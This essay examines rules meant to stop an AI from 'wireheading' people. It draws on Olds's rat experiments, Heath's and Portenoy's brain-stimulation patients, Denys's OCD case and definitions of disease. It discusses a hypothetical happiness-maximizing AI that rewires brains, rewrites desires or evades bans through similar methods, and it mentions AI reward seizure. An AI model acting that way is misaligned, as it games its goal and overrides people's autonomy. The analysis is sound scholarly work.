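# Psychotherapy and psychiatric treatment as tests of rules against wireheading

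## Wireheading and the rules proposed against it

Wireheading means making a person feel good by acting directly on the feeling, without changing their life or their understanding of it. The standard example is an electrode in the brain's reward system that produces pleasure whenever current flows. Wireheading matters in artificial intelligence because an AI tasked with making people happy might find that the electrode is the best way to do it. An anti-wireheading rule forbids such an AI from engineering contentment.

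Psychotherapy and psychiatric drugs make these rules hard to write. Both treatments also deliberately change beliefs, moods and desires, yet most people regard them as ordinary medicine. A rule strict enough to prevent wireheading by electrode may therefore also stop an AI from offering help that clinics routinely offer.

### Origin of the word

The idea of wireheading goes back to the early 1950s at McGill University, where the psychologist James Olds tried to place electrodes in a region of the rat brain that controls sleep and missed in one animal. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Olds gave the rat a mild electric shock to the brain each time it went to one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back to that corner. By the second day he could steer it to almost any spot by rewarding each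 step with a small shock. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms, giving it a shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to the place of the shock and stopped there, never going on to the food.

After the first report, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), Olds measured how hard rats would work to switch on the current themselves with a pedal. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour at the most effective sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate, though popular retellings often have the rat press until it dies. Rats also crossed a floor that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, enduring far more pain than rats that had gone a day without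 food would endure for a meal. The effect depended on the site. With an electrode further forward in the brain, a rat that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours, which looks like satiation. The rats could not report whether the current felt good, but later experiments on human patients partly answered that question.

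The American writer Larry Niven based fiction on the rat experiments. In his novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), set in 2123, a United Nations police agent identifies the body of an old friend, who sits grinning in an armchair with a month's growth of beard. A cord runs from a black cylinder in the top of his head to a wall socket. The narrator calls him a "current addict"; the name that stuck, "wirehead", comes from the same cycle of stories. AI researchers now also use the word for a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal, but anti-wireheading rules concern only what a machine might do to people.

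### The AI that maximizes happiness

Suppose engineers instruct a powerful AI to maximize a measure of human happiness. The AI could improve people's health, work and friendships, but this is slow and expensive and may not raise the measure for long. It could also act on people's brains, which would raise the measure directly, whatever their circumstances. Nothing in the instruction favors the slow route, so a capable maximizer would take the fast one.

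The scale of the task is another reason an AI might turn to wireheading. *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life holds roughly half a billion waking moments, if the felt present lasts about three seconds. Arranging good events for each of those moments, across billions of people, would be an enormous job for an AI, but a device that raised the happiness of every moment at once would complete it.

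More careful definitions of the goal do not obviously help. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider several in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. On one neuroscientific account, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small brain regions add to sensations. They argue that an AI maximizing pleasure in that sense could apply the gloss to every human sensation, or rebuild brains so that lying motionless on the ground received all of it. An AI with the goal of satisfying people's desires would do well to rewrite those desires. People want incoherent things, and one person's desires often conflict with another's, so it is easier to make everyone want something that is easy to provide.

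The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed how an AI can get around a ban on one method by using a similar one. An AI told to make people smile might paralyze their faces into smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes this example and Bostrom's version for the goal "make us happy", which ends with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers and a permanent loop of bliss.

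Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, also pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so somebody would have to define it in code. Researchers have since avoided this by training a model on many short descriptions of situations, together with human ratings of how pleasant each one is, so that it learns to rate new ones. *Happiness* gives the example of a score of −6 for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger. The model's rating is still a number that a machine can be set to increase.

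These arguments assume a machine that has great power over human brains and pursues its goal literally. Muehlhauser and Helm state both assumptions and compare the machine to a genie. An AI that had learned ordinary human attitudes might never consider the electrode. The case for a rule rests on the harm that could follow if that expectation were wrong.

### The experience machine and the hedonists

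All of this presumes that engineered bliss would be bad for the people who received it. The best-known argument for that view is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that gives you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. If pleasant experience were all that mattered, you would have no reason to refuse to plug in for life. Nozick thought we do have reasons to refuse, because we want to do things and not merely experience doing them, and because we want to be people of a certain kind, which someone floating in a tank is not.

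Most philosophers agree with him. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show that 77 percent of 1,642 philosophers would refuse the machine or lean toward refusing, and 13 percent would enter it or lean toward entering. But part of the resistance to the machine may be a preference for whatever life one already has. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose to leave, compared with 13 percent when he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

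Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and some of them welcome engineered happiness. The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s for abolishing suffering by biological means. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes him as saying that even a recreated Garden of Eden would contain suffering unless the human genome changed. But Pearce does not defend stimulating the brain with electrodes. Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, a revision of his 1999 essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, argues that Olds's rats were driven by compulsive wanting and probably felt little continuous pleasure. He proposes instead to raise the level around which a person's mood fluctuates, chiefly by changing genes, while leaving thought, motivation and relationships intact. The 1999 essay described "gradients" of wellbeing, so that some moments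 would still be better than others. Pearce also argues that engineered happiness differs from a machine gaming its reward, because the machine exploits the gap between a signal and what its designer meant by it, while humans have no designer whose purpose good feeling could go against.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees, for reasons that would hold even if the engineering were perfect. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls that the futurist Greg Stock predicted pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that he replied he would make sure never to take them. Yudkowsky wants a real discovery and a person who enjoys it, and he cares whether people became happy through their own efforts.

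This dispute is about whether anything besides how life feels can make it go better, and neither side has a proof. An AI that acted on millions of people would in effect decide the question for all of them. Even an undecided reader can accept this as a reason for a constraint.

### Nine candidate rules

The rules below turn common objections to engineered contentment into constraints on an AI charged with people's wellbeing.

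- Treat only illness: the AI may relieve a disorder but may not lift the mood of a healthy person.
- Set a ceiling on good feeling: the AI may raise a person's mood up to a certain level and no further.
- Cause no intoxication: the AI may not produce a high of the kind that people get from drugs.
- Keep feelings responsive to events: whatever the AI does, good news must still please the person and bad news must still hurt.
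- Work only through reasons: the AI may change how people feel only by giving them evidence and arguments that they can weigh for themselves.
- Instill no comforting falsehoods: the AI may not make people feel better by getting them to believe something untrue.
- Leave desires alone: the AI may help people get what they want but may not change what they want.
- Never optimize a score: the AI may not take any rating or measurement of happiness as the quantity to maximize.
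- Do only what the person will endorse: the AI may act on someone's mind only if that person will approve of it.

The rules differ in what an inspector would need to know to enforce them. To check a ceiling, the inspector needs to know only how the person feels now, but to check that a change came through reasons, the inspector must know how it happened. The rule about scores restricts the AI's goal but doesn't forbid any particular act. Pearce's program would break the rule about illness, since he wants to raise the mood of healthy people too, but it could satisfy the rule about responsive feelings.

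### The two-sided test

A rule passes the two-sided test if it forbids the pleasure electrode and permits treatments that doctors and patients widely accept as legitimate. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Forbidding the AI to affect anyone's mood would rule out the electrode but also kind words, while allowing whatever people enjoy would permit both therapy and the electrode.

The obvious rule, "put nothing in the brain", forbids the wireheading electrode but also deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver current at settings that a clinician can adjust. The location of the electrode doesn't distinguish treatment from wireheading either. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* deals with DBS for depression in the medial forebrain bundle, a nerve tract that rats press a lever with particular vigor to stimulate. The patient and the rat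 differ in their starting points. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes the rat at its lever as a mirror image of the depressed patient, because the patient struggles to pursue anything, while the rat pursues the current in preference to food and water.

A rule can also fail by allowing some forms of wireheading. The ban on comforting falsehoods prohibits Nozick's machine, which makes people believe they have friends and achievements they lack. But it allows an electrode that produces pure pleasure, because such pleasure need not involve any belief. The ban might still be useful alongside other rules.

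The test has limits. It takes both verdicts for granted, and a strict hedonist would question the first. (The Dalai Lama told the Society for Neuroscience in 2005 that he would be the first patient for a riskless electrode that removed negative emotions without harming intelligence and critical thought.) A rule could also pass by a trick, for instance by banning the electrode by name and permitting everything a medical regulator has approved, but then the regulator would be drawing the line.

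### The treatments and how trials measure them

Surgeons use DBS mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and researchers are testing it in severe depression. Besides DBS, three treatments come up most often. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is a talking treatment in which people examine and test the thoughts that keep them distressed, and change what they do. Someone convinced that their colleagues dislike them might list the evidence for and against, then invite one of them to lunch and see what happens. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) is a talking treatment that aims to help people act on their values while painful feelings are present, without trying to remove those feelings. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as fluoxetine, are the most common class of antidepressant. They slow the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals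 between nerve cells, but how this relieves depression remains unsettled.

Doctors cannot tell whether such treatments work just by watching patients improve, because many would improve anyway. Depression often lifts by itself, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. In a randomized trial, researchers therefore assign participants by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group. With enough participants, the groups should be similar in age, severity and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment.

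Drug trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient, because expecting to get better and receiving attention during a trial can improve people's reports of how they feel. This control is imperfect because some participants notice side effects such as nausea and work out that they have the real drug, which researchers call functional unblinding. Psychotherapy has no convincing equivalent of a placebo pill, so its trials often compare it with a waiting list or usual care. The same therapy tends to look more effective against a waiting list than against another credible treatment.

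Trials of depression usually measure the outcome on a symptom scale, a questionnaire or rating that sums symptoms into a score. The Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates such things as low mood, guilt and poor sleep, is a common one. Because scales differ, researchers convert the result into an effect size, the difference between the groups in units of the spread of scores:

effect size = (average of comparison group − average of treated group) / standard deviation

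The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a patient's score from the average. Suppose a trial ends with an average Hamilton score of 12 on the drug and 14 on placebo, with a standard deviation of 8. The effect size is 2/8, or 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of patients on the drug do better than the average patient on placebo, compared with 50 percent if the drug did nothing. Under the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

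A symptom scale records how people feel and function, and an effect size compares the totals, so an electrode that kept people blissful would probably score very well on this measure. The calculation is the same whether a patient improved by rethinking a belief, taking a pill or receiving an electric current, but most of the nine rules depend on how the improvement came about.

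## Experiments with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers

Every rule against wireheading has to forbid the pleasure electrode, and doctors have implanted electrodes of roughly that kind in people. The results were more mixed than the endless bliss in Niven's fiction. Some patients felt real pleasure, while others mainly felt an urge to keep pressing the button. Some of the harm came from how doctors ran the experiments.

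Even the rats were not simply blissful. Olds and Milner had shown that rats would work for current and pass up food to get it, but the drive faded quickly once the current stopped. In Olds's account in *Scientific American* (1956), the first rat with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. After half an hour Olds switched off the current, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock that it hadn't pressed for was enough to start it again. So the rat pressed hard only when it had just felt the current. An animal that remembered a great pleasure and longed to have it back would not behave this way.

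### Heath's program at Tulane

Robert Heath, who founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans, was the first to leave electrodes deep in patients' brains for long periods. He began in 1950, before Olds and Milner published. In *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), the psychologist Alan Baumeister puts the total at about 100 patients over three decades.

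Heath's first aim was to treat schizophrenia. He believed the illness was fundamentally a defect in the capacity for pleasure, and he told the journalists Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi, in *The Orgasmic Brain* (1986), that his patients lived in almost constant fear or rage because they had no pleasure to neutralize it. He therefore sent current into the septal region, an area deep in the front of the brain where Olds and Milner had also placed electrodes in rats. Most of the early patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals.

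In June 1952 Heath told a symposium that 13 of 19 patients with schizophrenia had improved markedly or significantly. His colleagues objected that he had no adequate control group and might have missed the region he was aiming for. According to a review of Lone Frank's biography of Heath, *The Pleasure Shock*, in The New York Review of Books, which draws on Baumeister's work, two of the patients died of brain abscesses and several others had seizures or infections. The patient Heath considered his best result, a 17-year-old girl, began having seizures on the operating table and spent two days in a coma. Heath's team later gave LSD and mescaline to patients with implanted electrodes to provoke psychosis and record it, not to treat them.

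Some of the stimulation lifted people's mood, at least for a time. Heath showed Hooper and Teresi a film from 1969 of a woman who had spent years in hospital with a severe psychotic illness. A technician in the next room, whom she could not hear, switched on the current. She smiled, then giggled, and told Heath that she didn't usually laugh at nothing and so must be laughing at something. When the technician raised the setting, she said, "You must be hitting some goody place."

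According to Baumeister, the press and the professional literature praised the program for almost twenty years, with rare exceptions, before public criticism began in the early 1970s. Protesters gathered at a conference that Heath attended in 1972, and a Senate subcommittee summoned him the following year. Tulane continued to honor him and named a professorship after him. Frank argues that Heath's critics judge him by later standards, in an interview for History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim*. Testing drugs on prisoners, for example, was common at the time. His former colleagues also remembered him as a humane doctor who replaced crowded wards with single rooms. Her argument is only a partial defense, because the work was highly controversial even before today's ethics standards existed, as O'Neal, Baker and colleagues (2017) note in *Dr.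 Robert G. Heath*.

### Patients who controlled the current

Heath gave some patients a belt-worn device with three or four buttons, each connected to an electrode in a different part of the brain, and the device counted the presses. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two of these patients. Heath compared what they told him about each site with how often they pressed, and he concluded that patients will stimulate a region at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This also matters for interpreting the rat experiments, where pressing was the only evidence available.

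The Yale brain researcher José Delgado describes what appear to be the same two patients in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969). Both pressed the septal button more than any other. One was a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep, who carried his device for seventeen weeks. He said the septal button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. For the other patient, who had epilepsy, it often brought on sexual thoughts.

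Whether an electrode gives pleasure at all depends on where it lies. Delgado reports results from another 65 patients, with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, in whom doctors tested 643 points, mostly in the front part of the brain:

| Number of points | How patients reacted |
|---|---|
| 360 | Relaxed and at ease, sometimes sleepy |
| 31 | Good mood with slight euphoria, often smiling |
| 8 | Abnormal euphoria, laughing out loud, wanting more |
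| 3 | Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction and no wish for more for a while |
| 38 | Sometimes pleasure, sometimes displeasure |
| About 200 | Anxiety, sadness, fear or emotional outbursts |

Only about one point in eighty produced anything like the wirehead's ecstasy. Far more produced a mild ease that few people would find alarming.

The current could also change what people wanted. One of Delgado's patients, a 36-year-old woman with epilepsy, giggled and flirted when he stimulated a point in her temporal lobe, and finally said she wanted to marry the therapist. In interviews before and after the stimulation, she behaved properly.

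### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with temporal lobe epilepsy, a long history of suicidal depression and a heavy drug habit. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. He was also gay, which American psychiatry then still classed as a disorder. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, describe using the pleasure from the electrode to start heterosexual arousal.

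Heath first showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film, which repelled him. The team then implanted electrodes at several sites. Stimulation of the septal region made B-19 feel pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that when he controlled the stimulation himself, he pressed the button 1,200 times in three hours on one occasion, and 1,500 and 900 times on two others. He protested every time the staff took the unit away. Even 1,500 presses in three hours is about one every seven seconds, a slower rate than that of Olds's first rat.

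B-19 now responded to the film with arousal. Heath hired a prostitute, who spent two hours with him in the laboratory while the team stimulated his brain and recorded its activity, and Heath reported that they had intercourse. He also maintained that B-19 stayed heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but Hooper and Teresi write that the conversion was only temporary. The psychiatrist Gregory Berns has pointed out that a man receiving septal stimulation could probably have had sex with anything. On that view, the encounter showed an effect of the stimulation and did not show that B-19's desires had changed. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and finding what he wanted in the data.

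B-19's consent is also disputed. Frank says that B-19 disliked his own sexuality, wanted to change it, and himself asked to try sex with a woman. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books replies that a society that shamed gay men had given him that wish, so Heath was wrong to look for the problem only in B-19 himself. It is doubtful that a suicidal man in custody could easily refuse his doctors. In 1973 a Michigan court ruled in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a case unconnected with Tulane, that a patient held involuntarily could not give informed consent to experimental brain surgery.

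### The woman with the thalamic electrode

The case closest to the popular idea of a wirehead came from ordinary pain treatment. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could switch on the current and adjust its strength herself.

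Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also caused erotic sensations. She ran the device continuously at 75 percent of its maximum strength and added short bursts at full strength, though these never brought her to orgasm. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She continued despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm and tampered with the device to get more current. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

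She sometimes begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years, her use of it led to frequent anxiety attacks, a sense of detachment from herself, bouts of excessive water drinking, and almost complete inactivity. Her family finally pressed her to get help, according to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from Frank's book. Portenoy and his colleagues concluded that the case "establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation". A single case can't show how common such addiction is.

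### Wanting and liking

The woman worked hard for a sensation that was making her miserable. A possible explanation comes from a theory by the psychologist Kent Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach. As *Can they Feel?*, a paper on pleasure in patients who cannot communicate, describes it, reward has three components. Liking is the pleasure itself, wanting is the motivation (not necessarily conscious) to get the reward, and learning is the set of associations and predictions that past rewards leave behind. Liking and wanting usually go together, which is why people confuse them, but they depend on different processes in the brain.

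Researchers can measure liking and wanting separately in rats. They judge liking by the facial expressions that rats, like other species, make when they taste something sweet, and wanting by how much effort the animal will make to get a reward. According to *On the physiology of jouissance*, interfering with the chemical messenger dopamine did not change rats' facial reactions to sugar, and raising dopamine in people is not enough to make them feel pleasure. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Terry Robinson: "large and robust" systems that include dopamine produce wanting, while "smaller and fragile" ones that do not need dopamine produce liking. The liking sites include what *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* calls hedonic hotspots, small patches within larger structures where stimulation can raise or lower the signs of pleasure depending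 on the exact spot. If this is right, a slightly misplaced electrode will more easily produce wanting than liking.

An experiment on human volunteers also distinguished the pleasure of a reward from its anticipation. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, and showed them erotic pictures or symbols of rewards such as money. The drug reduced their pleasure in the pictures more than in the symbols. It also lowered activity in reward-related brain regions when the reward arrived, but not while they anticipated it.

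In 2004 Berridge applied the distinction between wanting and liking to Heath's and Portenoy's patients. Gizmodo's *What's It Really Like To Have Your Pleasure Center Stimulated?*, which relies on John McQuaid's book *Tasty*, reports his doubts that the stimulation was pleasurable. He asked what kind of pleasure button a person would need to press every twelve seconds or so, and noted that B-19 never spoke of feeling great. But if each press gave only a short burst of current, as it did for Olds's rats, B-19 had to press often to keep it going. Moan and Heath also report that B-19 felt pleasure and euphoria, though they were hoping for that result and readers have only their account of what he said.

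The thalamic patient supports Berridge's view better, since she said that the current felt good but that she felt guilty and anxious while it ran. Heath's 1963 finding about pressing for reasons other than pleasure also supports it. Heath told Hooper and Teresi that people press heavily only when they are depressed, which suggests that some patients wanted relief. The patients in Delgado's table who laughed out loud are evidence against Berridge's view, as are the few who were satisfied and wanted no more. Most likely, the electrodes gave some pleasure and often much more wanting. An AI that judged people's happiness by what they kept choosing would have concluded that the woman with the ulcerated finger was happy.

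### What was wrong

At least five things may have been wrong in these cases. The current may have given little real pleasure. Patients may have been unable to stop. The stimulation displaced other things in their lives, as it did the woman's family. Some patients were in no position to give proper consent. And B-19's doctors were trying to make him heterosexual, a goal that came from other people's disapproval of him. A rule against wireheading should target whichever of these is essential to wireheading. One way to find out is to imagine that engineers build an electrode that gives intense and genuine pleasure, and that a healthy, well-informed adult asks for one.

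A rule against wireheading that rested on false pleasure or lack of consent would stop applying if the technology produced real pleasure and patients properly consented. The objection that the goal was imposed would also fail if the person wanted the pleasure for their own reasons. B-19's case shows how hard that can be to establish, because Frank may be right that B-19 asked for the change, and the reviewer may still be right about where his wish came from.

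Compulsion is harder to dismiss. The woman with the thalamic electrode freely accepted it as a treatment for pain, and later could neither stop using it nor reliably get others to stop her, so a free choice on the first day does not guarantee freedom a year later. But a rule that forbade only compulsion would permit an AI to run the current itself. The person would have no button to press and, while the current never stopped, perhaps nothing to crave. Most people would find that arrangement worse than Heath's.

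The remaining wrong is the loss of other ends. Part of this loss falls on other people, such as the woman's husband and children, and a hedonist can object to it as strongly as anyone. The rest falls on the person being stimulated, who no longer does anything. As in the dispute over Nozick's machine, a strict hedonist denies that this is a loss. Yet stimulation does not necessarily cause even this wrong. At the 31 points in Delgado's table that produced a good mood, patients enjoyed themselves with only slight euphoria and still behaved adequately. Someone with a device set to that level might keep a job and look after a family.

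If such a person is still a wirehead, it must be because their good mood has nothing to do with anything in their life. The woman in Heath's film felt amused, looked for a cause, and found only that somebody was doing something to her brain. Heath said that the treatment's effect had lasted and that she was doing well. Anyone who condemns the current only because her good mood was unrelated to her life must therefore also condemn what he regarded as her recovery.

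## Illness as the limit: treating disease and raising happiness

Heath could call the good mood of the woman in his film a recovery because she had been ill. The first candidate rule generalizes this, allowing an AI to change a person's mood or desires only to treat a disease. Even if the person is ill, the change must treat the illness.

Psychiatrists who implant electrodes already have to decide whether to follow this rule. Damiaan Denys, a pioneer of DBS for mental illness, described one such case to a Dutch newspaper in 2007. He had operated on a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness in which intrusive thoughts drive people to repeat acts such as washing or checking. Her compulsions did not ease after the operation, but at one setting of the stimulator she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave it there because she finally felt well. Denys answered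 that his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and switched the device off. He told the newspaper that doctors who did otherwise would be trading in happiness. Schermer (2011) examines whether he was right in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*.

Others in the field agree with him. Schermer cites an ethics code, drafted by the Neuromodulation Society, that restricts psychiatric brain surgery to restoring normal function and relieving distress and suffering. Nautilus reports that the neurologist Helen Mayberg, who led the first study of DBS for severe depression, told Lone Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Raised mood during DBS is also fairly common. According to Medicom (2021), about half of 70 patients with severe OCD responded to DBS, and 39 percent had passing symptoms of hypomania, a period of raised mood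 and energy milder than mania.

### Was the patient better off?

Doctors sometimes pursue a benefit they weren't looking for. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes two other patients in whom DBS did not treat the intended condition. One man had an anxiety disorder, and his doctors put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. His anxiety did not improve, but his alcohol dependence went into remission, and the team proposed stimulating the same site to treat addiction. The other man had morbid obesity, and surgeons stimulated his hypothalamus. He kept gaining weight, but his verbal memory improved, and the researchers proposed stimulating a neighboring structure to treat dementia.

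Both teams could link the accidental benefit to a disease, while Denys saw only happiness. Schermer notes that the young woman's good mood might have been a depression lifting, since many people with OCD are also depressed, or a symptom of mania. If it was a depression lifting, the illness rule would have supported keeping the setting. A second diagnosis would have reversed the decision, even though the current and the feeling were the same.

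Schermer doubts that the goals of medicine settle whether doctors should raise happiness. On a widely accepted account, those goals are to cure maladies, relieve the suffering they cause and promote health, so whether happiness belongs among them depends on what health means. Doctors also provide services that treat no disease, such as beta blockers for stage fright and cosmetic surgery. She replies that existing practice may be wrong, and that the border between treatment and enhancement (improving someone who is already healthy) can be blurred without being meaningless, just as dusk does not erase the difference between day and night. Still, calling an act enhancement does not show that it is wrong. Her own reasons for limiting doctors are the patient's best interest, the fair use of scarce surgical skill, and doctors' lack of training in how people should live. The last two might not restrain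 an AI, which could be cheap to consult and know a great deal about how people's lives go.

The remaining question is whether the setting was good for the patient. It was if how life feels is all that matters. Schermer thinks Nozick's experience machine counts against this view, and perhaps counts more heavily here, because the stimulator made her happy without giving her a reason to be, not even the illusion of an achievement. If her compulsions still kept her from a job or from close relationships, her life was the same as before, except that she minded it less.

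Schermer still gives weight to the patient's own view. She adopts the philosopher Wayne Sumner's theory, on which a person's life goes well if they are satisfied with it, know the true facts about it, and judge it by their own values. Someone who knew that a current caused her mood and that her compulsions were as bad as ever would probably not be satisfied, so Schermer thinks Denys's decision was justified in general. But she allows that a well-informed patient might prefer the happy setting to being disabled and miserable, and that refusing her would look paternalistic once doctors had tried every alternative.

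Denys's team had not yet found a setting that reduced her compulsions, so switching off the current let them keep looking. If the search had failed for good, the illness rule would still have required Denys to switch off the current, which would only have returned her to her misery. The case supports looking for a real treatment first, but gives much less support to a permanent ban.

### Three definitions of disease

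A rule that refers to disease needs a definition of disease, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. *What is in a name?*, a review of fifty years of proposals for defining mental disorder, sorts the proposals into those that require some dysfunction in the individual and those that require distress or disability.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse has defended the best-known definition of disease as dysfunction since the 1970s. A part of the body or mind has a function if it typically contributes to survival or reproduction, and a person has a disease if some part works less well than is statistically normal for their species, sex and age. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, insists that this involves no value judgment, so a biologist could apply it to an animal or a plant. On this definition, as long as compulsions depart from normal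 function, Denys was right, because the setting restored no function and so treated no disease.

The definition also means that the rule must exempt only changes that treat a disease, not every change made to someone who has one. Boorse holds that a single dead cell is a trivial piece of pathology and that, to a pathologist, no one is entirely normal. He counts warts and the tiny red spots called cherry angiomas as diseases even when they do no harm. If having a disease were enough for an exemption, an AI could engineer bliss in anyone with a wart.

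The second definition comes from Jerome Wakefield, who calls a mental disorder a harmful dysfunction. Varga (2011), in *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach*, quotes its two criteria: the disorder must harm the person by the standards of their culture, and it must result from the failure of some internal mechanism to do what evolution selected it to do. The young woman's compulsions presumably met both. The happy setting left the mechanism as it was but may have reduced the harm, since she seemed to mind her symptoms less. The setting was therefore a partial treatment if reducing the harm is enough, as it is when a doctor prescribes a painkiller, but no treatment at all if the mechanism must be repaired. Because the culture's standards decide what is harmful, her report that she felt well would not settle how much harm remained.

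Nordenfelt (2007), in *Understanding the Concept of Health*, defines health by what the whole person can do. Someone is completely healthy if, in standard circumstances, they can achieve all their vital goals, the states of affairs that are together just enough for minimal happiness in the long run. In his example, stomach pain keeps a man called John from work. John knows he is ill before any doctor examines him, and he is well again when the pain has gone and he can go back to work, whatever the state of his cells.

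Schermer points out that if being happy is one of the patient's vital goals, then on this definition the setting may have improved her health. She worries that the same reasoning would count an athlete as a patient if he badly wants to be a champion high-jumper but can't jump high enough. Nordenfelt could reply that happiness is an emotion that comes from recognizing that life is as one would like it to be. A mood produced by current involves no such recognition. He also holds that a sick person can be very happy and a healthy one unhappy, which fits the young woman's case. But he accepts that feeling well can make people more capable. If the good mood had let her work or see friends despite her compulsions, the setting would have made her healthier on his definition, and Denys would have been wrong to turn it off.

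So Boorse's definition rules out the setting, and Wakefield's leaves it open. Under Nordenfelt's, the answer depends on what she could do while the current was on, which Denys's account does not mention. The World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being would permit it. But that definition would make almost everyone ill, as Nordenfelt complains, and a rule based on it would hardly restrain an AI.

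### Homosexuality as a diagnosis

A rule can leave the definition of illness to doctors and allow the AI to treat whatever the official manual lists, but the manual can be wrong. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, recounts that the first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Psychoanalysts claimed, without good evidence, to cure it. Meanwhile the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave psychological tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men.

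Gay activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's meetings in 1970 and 1971 and then won a hearing. Robert Spitzer, who led the subcommittee on homosexuality, reviewed the other disorders in the association's diagnostic manual and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or a general impairment in social functioning, but that homosexuality did not. The trustees removed it from the manual in December 1973, and when opponents forced a referendum, 58 percent of the 10,000 members who voted upheld the decision.

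The manual still covered the subject through a new diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change. A version of this diagnosis survived until 1987. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were also mentally ill. According to Drescher, the new diagnosis legitimized therapies that tried to make gay people straight.

An AI that followed the official manual in 1970 could therefore have tried to change the desires of every gay person in the United States and called it medicine. The illness rule would have let it change whom a contented gay man loved, but not make him happier. After 1973, it could still have tried to change the desires of gay people who were unhappy about them. That would have included B-19 if he wanted to change, as Frank believes he did.

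Boorse's definition of disease would not clearly have stopped the psychiatrists of 1970 from classifying homosexuality as one. According to Varga, Boorse accepts that homosexuality might count as a disease on his theory, because it may reduce reproduction, but adds that health professionals need not treat every disease. Varga also argues that Boorse compares people with others of the same age and sex, though no biological fact shows why those are the right groups or why sexual orientation shouldn't define one as well. If it did, gay people would be normal for their group. Choosing the comparison group therefore already involves judging which differences are acceptable.

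Under Wakefield's definition, homosexuality stops being a disorder if society no longer regards it as harmful, even if some mechanism has failed, though it could be a disorder wherever people still regard it as harmful. Nordenfelt's definition does better, since a gay man can usually reach his own vital goals unless other people stop him. But someone still has to decide that a hostile society is not among his "standard circumstances".

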